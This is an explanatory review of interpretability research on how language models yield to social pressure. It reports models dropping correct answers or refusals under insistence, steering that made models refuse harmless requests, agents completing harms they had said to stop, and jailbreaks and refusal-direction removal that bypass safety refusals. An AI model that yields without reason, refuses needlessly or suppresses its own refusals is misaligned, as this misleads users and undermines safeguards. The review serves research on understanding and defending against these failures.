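# Internal representations that mediate a language model's yielding to social pressure

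## How a model's internal state is read and changed, and what counts as yielding

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants run on such models, and they often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. A user asks whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, and the model correctly answers humans. The user offers no evidence against this, replying only, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model then apologises and changes its answer to the Stegosaurus.

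Social pressure is anything in the input that pushes a model to agree or comply without giving it an adequate reason, such as insistence, flattery, urgency or unearned authority. A model yields when it changes an answer or complies with a request because of social pressure. Researchers more often use the term sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user in ways that make the model's answers less accurate. Sycophancy and yielding overlap only partly, since a model can flatter a user who applied no pressure or drop a refusal under pressure without flattering anyone.

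Early experiments measured yielding only from the answers models gave. *Are You Sure?* (2023) compared five scripted challenges, which ranged from "Are you absolutely certain about that?" to a user who claimed a doctorate in linguistics, and counted how often models changed their answers. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it computes its output. They look for internal quantities that carry the effect of the pressure, then alter them to see whether the behaviour changes. This requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, which the companies behind the leading assistants mostly keep private. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and mainly from those with about 1 to 32 billion parameters. It is usually unclear whether a result also holds for larger models.

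### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers then revises the list in turn. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one token. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per activation, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation.

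A layer computes a correction to the list and adds it to what was already there. Researchers call the running total for each token the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form that comes down to

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

where h is the activation. The final activation is the starting list plus everything that the layers added on the way, so a researcher can ask how much any single component contributed.

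The attention output is the sum of the outputs of many attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for each token it can draw on and adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms each token's list of numbers separately and moves nothing between tokens. When a user doubts a model's first answer, the model begins its second answer from the activation at the last token of the input. The user's words of doubt are at earlier positions, so only attention can bring information about them to that last token.

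### Finding a direction

An activation of 1,536 numbers is a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the input or behaviour varies. For example, the much-studied refusal direction separates requests a model declines from those it fulfils. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They add that a direction can control a behaviour without being the only place where the model represents it.

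The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects activations from two sets of examples, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean of h over set A − mean of h over set B

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, took set A from cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct went on to disagree with the user and set B from cases in which it agreed. The method keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If a model yields mostly on hard questions, subtracting the average for firm answers from the average for yielding ones gives a direction that partly encodes difficulty. Aamir and Bin Adil guarded against this by taking the difference between yielding and holding firm on each question, then averaging those differences.

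A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and w · h is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that p is a probability. Since w is itself a vector in activation space, a trained probe also supplies a direction. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

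Both methods can produce a direction from noise. When each activation has 1,536 numbers and there are only a few dozen examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even groups drawn at random. A high score on the examples that produced the direction is therefore weak evidence. Aamir and Bin Adil scored each question using a direction computed only from the other questions, and reran the whole procedure on shuffled labels to measure the score expected by chance.

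### Changing an activation

Steering means adding a direction to activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + a v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a reverses the direction. If v points from holding firm towards yielding, a negative a should make the model yield less. In Buchan's experiment, at least 88% of responses remained valid at strengths up to 2.0, but at 4.0 the output broke down and fewer than 68% were valid. A model that no longer writes coherent replies will agree less often, so steering experiments also need to check the quality of the text.

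Projection removal deletes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. For a v of unit length,

h′ = h − (h · v) v

In a model with only two numbers per activation, h might be (3, 1) and v might be (0.6, 0.8). The vector v has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product h · v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which measures how much of h lies along v. Multiplying v by 2.6 gives (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting that from h leaves (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of this result with v is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so nothing along v remains, and the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged.

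Steering with a = −2.6 would have given the same answer for this h, but the two operations differ on other inputs. Projection removal leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component along v, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Projection removal is therefore suited to testing whether a behaviour depends on a direction, and steering to testing whether pushing along that direction changes the behaviour.

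### Patching, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. A researcher might run the dinosaur question once with a neutral follow-up and once with the user's doubt, then copy the output of one attention head from the second run into the first. If the wrong answer becomes more likely, that head's output carries some of the pressure's effect. Barez and colleagues describe a common way to measure this effect. If the wrong answer has probability 0.1 after the neutral follow-up, 0.7 after the doubt, and 0.4 in the neutral run with the patched head, the patch has recovered half of the difference, since (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.5.

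Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe an earlier study that used the method to find where a model retrieves a fact. The researchers added noise to the name "Space Needle" so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle", then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones made the model produce "Seattle" again. The approach takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that the result can also depend on the choice of the two prompts, the size of the piece swapped and the measure of the output.

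The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if it were the last. To choose its next token, a model multiplies the final activation by a matrix, W, that gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies W to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logits = W h

A researcher can do this at every layer to follow which answer the model favours. If the middle layers favour the correct answer and the late layers favour the user's, that suggests the pressure took effect in between. Barez and colleagues caution that middle layers may hold information in a format that W does not fit, and that a token the lens recovers may play no part in what the later layers compute.

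Difference in means and probes both need someone to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

Each f is a candidate feature, each z is the strength of that feature in the current activation, and nearly all the z values are zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large values of z. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers, so an activation of 2,048 numbers gets at least 32,768 candidates. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A label such as "flattery" is a guess about what the feature does until someone changes the feature and observes the model's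 behaviour. The dictionary can also be faulty, since features may duplicate or absorb one another.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that later layers use it. For example, Genadi and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B that recognised sycophantic replies with up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering the residual stream along the probes' directions gave weak and irregular control over sycophancy.

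Two studies on other subjects show that the information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from certain tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction down into sparse autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

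Interventions such as steering show that changing an activation changes behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a probe provides. But a large enough push can put a model into a state that no ordinary input produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. A null result is ambiguous too, because a model may hold the same information in several places and behave the same after one copy is removed. Neither a probe nor an intervention alone shows that a model normally uses a representation in order to yield. The evidence is better when several results agree: the direction predicts yielding on new questions, removing it reduces yielding, patching in its value from a real run under pressure restores yielding, and a random direction of the same size has none of these effects. Even careful work rarely gives a complete account. Barez and colleagues estimate that a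 typical circuit, or set of cooperating components, explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variation.

Good evidence about a model's internal state also doesn't guarantee that its errors can be fixed. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that interventions failed to correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

### When a model should change its answer

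A model is sometimes right to change its answer when challenged. Warranted updating means changing an answer because the input contains evidence or an argument that justifies the change. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a precise way to distinguish warranted updating from yielding.

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and that this confidence is accurate. Users challenge right answers 20% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time. A challenge is then some evidence of a mistake, since it is three times as likely after a wrong answer. The model's confidence after a challenge should be

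P(right | challenge) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 0.57

The answer is still more likely right than wrong, so the model should keep it, perhaps with a remark that it is less certain than before. Now let the objection come from a source that disputes wrong answers equally often but right ones only 2% of the time:

P(right | dispute) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.016 / 0.136 ≈ 0.12

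Here the model should give up its answer. The objection can be worded identically in the two cases. The gap between 57% and 12% comes entirely from how often each source objects to correct answers.

Repeating the same challenge adds no evidence. A user who has learned nothing since the first challenge is equally likely to repeat it whether the answer is right or wrong, so the repetition cancels out of the formula. A model that treated each repetition as an independent challenge would lower the probability it gives its answer from 57% to 31% at the second challenge and to 13% at the third, almost as low as the reliable source would take it. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, found something similar. Three identical assertions can make a model abandon a correct answer, while its reported confidence stays almost the same.

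A message can also carry evidence in its content, whoever sends it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond when their first answer is followed by bare disagreement or by a reference note with relevant facts, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article. The paper counts a change from right to wrong after bare disagreement as unsupported yielding, and a change from wrong to right after the note as rational updating. Presenting the same notes as the user's own opinion led all four open-weight models tested to make fewer corrections; for Llama-3.1-8B the rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%. Much of that drop is hard to justify if the content of a note can be checked.

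The same reasoning applies to refusals, with "this request is safe to fulfil" in place of "this answer is right". A plea of urgency is weak evidence that a request is safe, because people with harmful aims can write one as easily as anyone else.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer must be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the final answer is correct, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. On this view, a model that drops a wrong answer merely because the user insisted has yielded, even if its new answer is right. Yielding also does not require a motive to please. Shapira and colleagues told four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief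 shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

Most experiments nevertheless rely on correctness, because it is easy to score. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after a challenge, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. In the tests by Genadi and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B went from correct to incorrect on 21% of all questions, but its flip rate was about 41% because only about half of its initial answers were correct. Aamir and Bin Adil also separate flips from cases in which the model withdraws its answer without committing to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object to any single score that counts every change of answer, because it doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in. They replay each conversation without the user's challenge to see how many answers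 would have changed anyway.

A finer method asks models for probabilities and compares how far they shift with what Bayes' rule allows. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) treats a user's opinion as evidence. It presents the same opinion once as an unnamed third party's and once as the user's own, and counts any extra shift towards the opinion when it is the user's as sycophantic. This assumes that the user is no better informed than the third party, which is reasonable for the moral and social judgements the paper studies but less so for facts about the user's own life.

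*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) avoided that assumption by telling the model how accurate its fictitious adviser was. The stated accuracy determined the ideal response. In trials that hid the model's first answer from it, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as an ideal Bayesian observer would have when advice contradicted that answer, but only about 1.1 times as much when advice agreed. The model changed its mind in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The same model can therefore give too much weight to disagreement and also hold too firmly to what it has already written.

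A good defence against social pressure must reduce the weight of poor reasons while preserving the weight of good ones. A model that never changed its answer would have a flip rate of zero, but also a recovery rate of zero. Shapira and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in current systems, using questions where the suggested answer was right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in only 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. An internal intervention carries the same risk. If the direction that a researcher removes encodes a general readiness to change an answer, the model will stop responding to evidence as well as to pressure.

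## Refusal directions and pressure to comply

A model can yield to pressure by dropping a refusal as well as a correct answer. Much of the research on what happens inside a model when it refuses builds on a 2024 experiment in which manipulating a single direction turned refusals off and on. Later work confirmed that such directions control refusal but revised the view of what they represent. It also suggests that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

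### The original refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction, and computed the difference in means (harmful minus harmless). These tokens are the same for every request because they belong to the chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's message from the model's reply. The model processes them just before it begins to answer.

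This gave one candidate direction for each layer and template position. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation requests with little change to other behaviour. They then ran two tests on new requests.

To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, they removed the activations' component along it at every layer and token. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after the removal they mostly stopped refusing and often wrote unsafe content. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it to the activations for 100 harmless requests, and the models refused those too. For example, the steered Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

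"Necessary" and "sufficient" here describe the effects of the interventions. The tests do not rule out other directions with the same effects or establish what this direction represents. The models refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the difference in means between the two sets reflects both harmfulness and refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers.

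Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested more closely whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself uses the direction to refuse. They measured the log-odds of a refusal at the end of the prompt, which averaged 4.9 on 64 harmful requests, or a probability of about 99%. When they disabled the connections between components that contributed most to the direction, the log-odds fell to −9.7, a probability close to zero. Disabling the same number of random connections left the log-odds above 4.5. They then restored only the activations' values along the refusal direction, one number per token, and the log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. Those values therefore carried most of the refusal signal that the model had lost.

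### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A request may be too vague to answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and it was close to 0 for several pairs. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for vague or unsupported requests.

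The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced and barely in the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 requests, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. A direction that made a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones would have raised refusals only for the harmful ones, but in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the two refusal rates rose together.

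| Requests used to find the direction | Style of the steered refusals | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | Stress that the model is not human | 88% | 85% |
| Incomplete | Terse expressions of confusion | 65% | 70% |
| Need an ability the model lacks | Stress impossibility | 92% | 90% |
| Hate speech | Moral judgements or disclaimers | 100% | 100% |
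| General safety | Refer to safety, illegality or harm | 99% | 100% |

Across all eleven directions and all three models, overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, about the same as at the start. Most of these results come from strengths at which a model refuses nearly everything, so the directions could not differ much. Joad and colleagues report the same parallel rise at lower strengths, though the directions for vague and unsupported requests took effect more gradually.

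The directions differed more when they were removed. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as people. Removing a direction estimated from all eleven categories together suppressed refusals much more broadly than removing most of the single-category directions. Analysis with sparse autoencoders may explain these results. A small core of features was active in refusals of every kind, while a longer list of features appeared in only one or a few categories, and each direction combined the shared core with some of the specialised features.

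Steering therefore still acts as the single control found in 2024, although the model's representation of refusal is richer. This is discouraging for a defence against pressure, because steering a model along any of these directions makes it refuse more often but does not help it tell which requests it should refuse.

### Refusal in models that reason first

Some models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before their final answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) examined whether steering still controls refusal in one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering.

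The effect of steering depended on the model's written reasoning. When Yang and colleagues kept the reasoning that the model had written without steering, steering turned at most 43% of the refusals into compliance. This rose to 70% with no reasoning and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. When they gave the new reasoning to the unsteered model, it complied with 48% of the requests. The original reasoning therefore partly offset the steering, and reasoning written under steering weakened refusal even after the steering stopped.

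All of this comes from one model of 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues did not test which statements in the reasoning mattered. Results from GPT-OSS-20B are similar, but the samples are tiny. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that reasoning text that presented a request as harmful led the model to refuse all seven harmless requests tested. Text that excused a harmful request led it to comply in six of ten cases that it normally refused, and in five of ten when the experiment was repeated. If reasoning can both cause and prevent refusals, social pressure could act on a reasoning model by changing its reasoning, and an intervention on a single refusal direction might miss that effect.

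### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed the ambiguity in the original contrast by studying a model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. These cases let them distinguish the harm in a request from the model's response to it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markup.

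Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse it. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to other harmful requests at the first position and to accepted harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to refused harmful requests at the second.

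Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the end of the instruction. They report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to a harmless request can cause a refusal, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two. The researchers therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers.

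For a request to make a cake, the unsteered answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it unchanged. For a request to make a bomb, the unsteered answer was "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". The harmfulness direction therefore shifted the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" whether or not that was correct.

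A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' summary of the work objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. If the refusal direction represented a decision to decline, the steered model should not have answered at all. The researchers replied that the direction mainly elicits words of refusal, whose meaning depends on context, and that this may be shallower than true refusal. Their experiment therefore supports the view that the harmfulness direction represents something other than refusal more strongly than it supports any conclusion about how a model decides to refuse.

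Later studies mostly support the separation between the harm and refusal directions, but its extent varies with depth and between models. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found it in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a multilingual model. Harm could be read from the middle layers along nearly the same direction in English and several Indian languages, and the model formed the refusal later, along a different direction. This could explain how a model can detect harm about equally well in several languages but refuse less reliably in some.

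The evidence that the harmfulness direction causes judgements is more mixed. Reblitz-Richardson added such a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and reversed 33% of its replies about harm. The same method at first reversed 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a follow-up that matched the size of the added vector and compared its effect with that of random directions reversed none. Measurement is also a problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that, in 71 of 75 training runs, activations along a harm direction depended largely on which token ended the instruction.

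Studies also disagree about how readily recognition leads to refusal. Zhao and colleagues induced refusals by adding their harmfulness direction, whereas *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that amplifying a harm-recognition direction, even very strongly, did not increase refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that what refusal depends on differs between models. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 matched pairs of requests and swapped only the activation dimensions that represent moral content. Swapping more of these dimensions transferred up to 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only about a quarter of the effect on refusal. With so few pairs, the gap between the two is statistically uncertain.

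In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral dimensions transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Removing the refusal direction lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, but OLMo's only from 75% to 73%. A model may therefore stop refusing a request without changing its assessment of it, but this is not guaranteed.

### What pressure could leave intact

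The separation matters because pressure could weaken a refusal without changing the model's recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers a model would normally refuse. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the internal signal of harm. Role-play and some persuasive framing can leave the distinction between harmful and harmless requests largely intact while weakening its link to refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examined this pattern in three model families.

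Some attacks do suppress recognition of harm. Chua and colleagues found that certain disguised requests produced little or no harm signal while the model read them. The signal often returned while the model wrote the harmful reply, but by then it rarely stopped the reply. So a single measurement before the answer begins can miss harm that a later one would detect.

A harm signal that persists under pressure can be useful even when the model does not act on it. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by the group its activations fall into. On one class of jailbreak prompts given to Qwen2, Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

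Behavioural tests also show that a system's correct judgement when asked is poor evidence that it will act accordingly. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where carrying on would harm someone. The agents carried out 18 to 51% of the harms, and in 81 to 89% of those cases they had said to stop when asked directly. Asking again just before the harmful step reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points. The experiment did not examine activations or add social pressure, so it cannot show why the agents continued.

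### Refusing harm and resisting false claims

A model goes against what the user wants both when it refuses a harmful request and when it rejects the user's false claim. If the same components support both behaviors, reducing sycophancy might also strengthen refusals, and weakening one behavior might weaken the other. The evidence so far suggests that the two are partly connected.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophancy directions with refusal directions in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The sycophancy directions pointed partly opposite to the refusal directions, and steering along them generally increased compliance with harmful requests. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that raising arousal, an axis running from calm to excited, lowers refusal and increases sycophancy.

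Refusal and sycophancy can have overlapping directions without using the same features. A small single-author study posted on the forum LessWrong compared features directly, using sparse autoencoders on layers 7 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The author estimated which features most influenced refusal of harmful requests, and which most influenced sycophancy when a prompt claimed that three other AIs agreed on a wrong answer. The two lists shared no features at any layer. Refusal features were most influential around layer 11 and sycophancy features around layer 18.

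This is weak evidence of full independence. In most layers, only a handful of the dictionary's tens of thousands of features passed the author's threshold, and weaker features could still overlap. Many weak features together could produce the opposition between directions that Li and colleagues measured. The comparison also checked for shared features only within each layer, so it would miss an early feature for one behaviour that influences a later feature for the other. The autoencoders came from the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant. The strongest sycophancy feature also responded to logical and mathematical notation.

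Other comparisons also find differences between refusal and sycophancy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu needed 699 of about 261,000 connections to reproduce the model's value along the refusal direction, but more than 16,000 for a sycophancy direction read from the prompt. They induced sycophancy with instructions rather than user pressure, and did not measure how far the two sets of connections overlapped. In Gemma 2, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) associates failed refusals with a shift towards producing procedures, and sycophancy with a broad weakening of independent evaluation.

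Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) ran the most direct test of whether one behaviour affects the other, reported in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They trained three Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters, partly on sycophantic replies. In some runs they added a sycophancy feature to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. The added feature supplied some of the sycophancy needed to produce those replies, so training built less of it into the model's own parameters.

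In the largest model, this left 62% less sycophancy than ordinary training on the same replies, but refusals of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms. The smallest model refused such requests less often, and random features sometimes improved refusal as much as the sycophancy feature did. A model can therefore become much less sycophantic without getting better at refusing harmful requests.

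Ordinary training on sycophantic replies substantially weakened refusal when Wang and colleagues added a fixed passage urging the model to comply, even though the requests' harmful aims were the same as before. Selected versions trained with the added feature recovered part of the loss, including about 95% of it in the largest model. These results suggest that learning to please users weakens a model's ability to keep refusing under pressure more than its ability to refuse in the first place.

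Two features of the experiment limit that conclusion. Harmful requests were one of the seven types of conflict Wang and colleagues used to find the sycophancy feature, so the feature may partly represent compliance with such requests. They also did not measure whether the trained models still recognised the pressured requests as harmful, so the loss of refusal could have come from weaker recognition or from a weaker link between recognition and refusal.

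## How a wrong opinion overrides the right answer, and what remains of that answer

Under some jailbreaks, a model complies with a request that its activations still represent as harmful. Similarly, a model might adopt a user's wrong answer while its activations still represent the right one. Researchers have looked for this by tracking the right answer through the layers of a model that yields, and by searching for other traces of the model's knowledge.

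### How often a wrong opinion wins

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. In the plain version, a model saw only the question and its four options. In the opinion version, the user also stated a belief in one of the three wrong options, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

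This figure includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so it is not a flip rate. A model that chose answers at random would agree with the user 25% of the time. Following a suggestion is also somewhat reasonable when a model can't answer the question itself. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) avoids this problem by building its examples of sycophancy only from facts that a model judges correctly.

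### Where the preference turns

To find where the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the position where the answer begins. This gave a logit for each of the four options at every layer. They rescaled these logits into a Decision Score:

DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose the correct answer is D, the user believes B, and the logits at some layer are 2 for A, 6 for B, 1 for C and 5 for D. The range is 6 − 1 = 5, so B scores (6 − 1) / 5 = 1, D scores (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8, A scores 0.2 and C scores 0. At this layer, the user's answer scores highest and the correct answer scores slightly lower.

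The score doesn't measure how strong the preference is. Dividing all four logits by ten leaves every score unchanged but lowers B's probability among the four options from 72% to 31%. A score of 1 can therefore reflect anything from near certainty to a slight preference.

In Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in layers 1 to 10. Results for the prompts with and without the user's opinion diverged at about layers 16 to 19. The correct answer pulled ahead when the prompt left out the opinion, but when the prompt included it, the user's answer pulled ahead and was dominant by about layer 19. The corresponding shift in Qwen came at layer 22.

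When the prompt contained the user's opinion, Llama's scores never showed a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. The opinion seems to stop that preference from forming, so it overrides the answer the model would have given without the opinion, rather than one the model had already settled on.

Wang and colleagues also compared the full next-token distributions that the logit lens produced for the two versions. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

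D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

P comes from the plain prompt and Q from the prompt with the opinion, and the result is zero when the two are identical. It stayed near zero through the early and middle layers, then peaked at about layer 23 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen, after the preference had shifted. Wang and colleagues infer two stages, a change in the preferred answer followed by a deeper change in the representation. But both measures rely on the logit lens, which can miss information in middle layers, so the opinion may already have changed the activations there without either measure detecting it.

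### What the patching shows

Wang and colleagues next swapped activations between the plain prompt and the version containing the user's opinion. Copying an activation from the plain run into the opinion run cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised agreement on plain prompts to 47%. They conclude that representations in the late layers cause the sycophancy.

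The choice of layer weakens this conclusion. They patched Llama at layer 32, which they describe as the peak of the KL divergence, although elsewhere they put that peak at about layer 23. Layer 32 is Llama's last, so replacing its activation nearly replaces the output and would work wherever in the model the effect arose. The 47% is also close to Llama's normal rate of agreement when a user states an opinion, as one would expect if the patch simply carried over the finished answer. Patching layers 10 to 20 would better test where the preference forms.

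### "I believe" and "they believe"

Wang and colleagues also varied who held the opinion. In some prompts the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. Others attributed the same description and belief to someone else, as in "they believe". In a longer version of the paper, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) list the rates of agreement with the wrong answer:

| Model | Wording | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
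|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I believe" | 48.7% | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "They believe" | 23.9% | 37.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "I believe" | 43.0% | 38.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "They believe" | 23.5% | 31.6% | 34.1% |

Wang and colleagues found that all seven models agreed more often with an opinion introduced by "I believe" than with one introduced by "they believe", by 13.6% on average. The first-person wording also produced a larger KL divergence from the plain prompt in Llama's final layers. They suggest this happens because models treat "I" as a direct appeal and "they" as a detached report.

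Users' claims about their own expertise made little difference. Wang and colleagues report an effect of no more than 4.4% for any model, although their table shows a spread of about 7 percentage points for Pythia 6.9B. They argue that models do not represent expertise at all. In Llama's last layer, the average activations for the three levels of claimed expertise had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997 with one another, while those for an opinion without a sentence of self-description pointed in almost the opposite direction. That difference could simply reflect the missing sentence.

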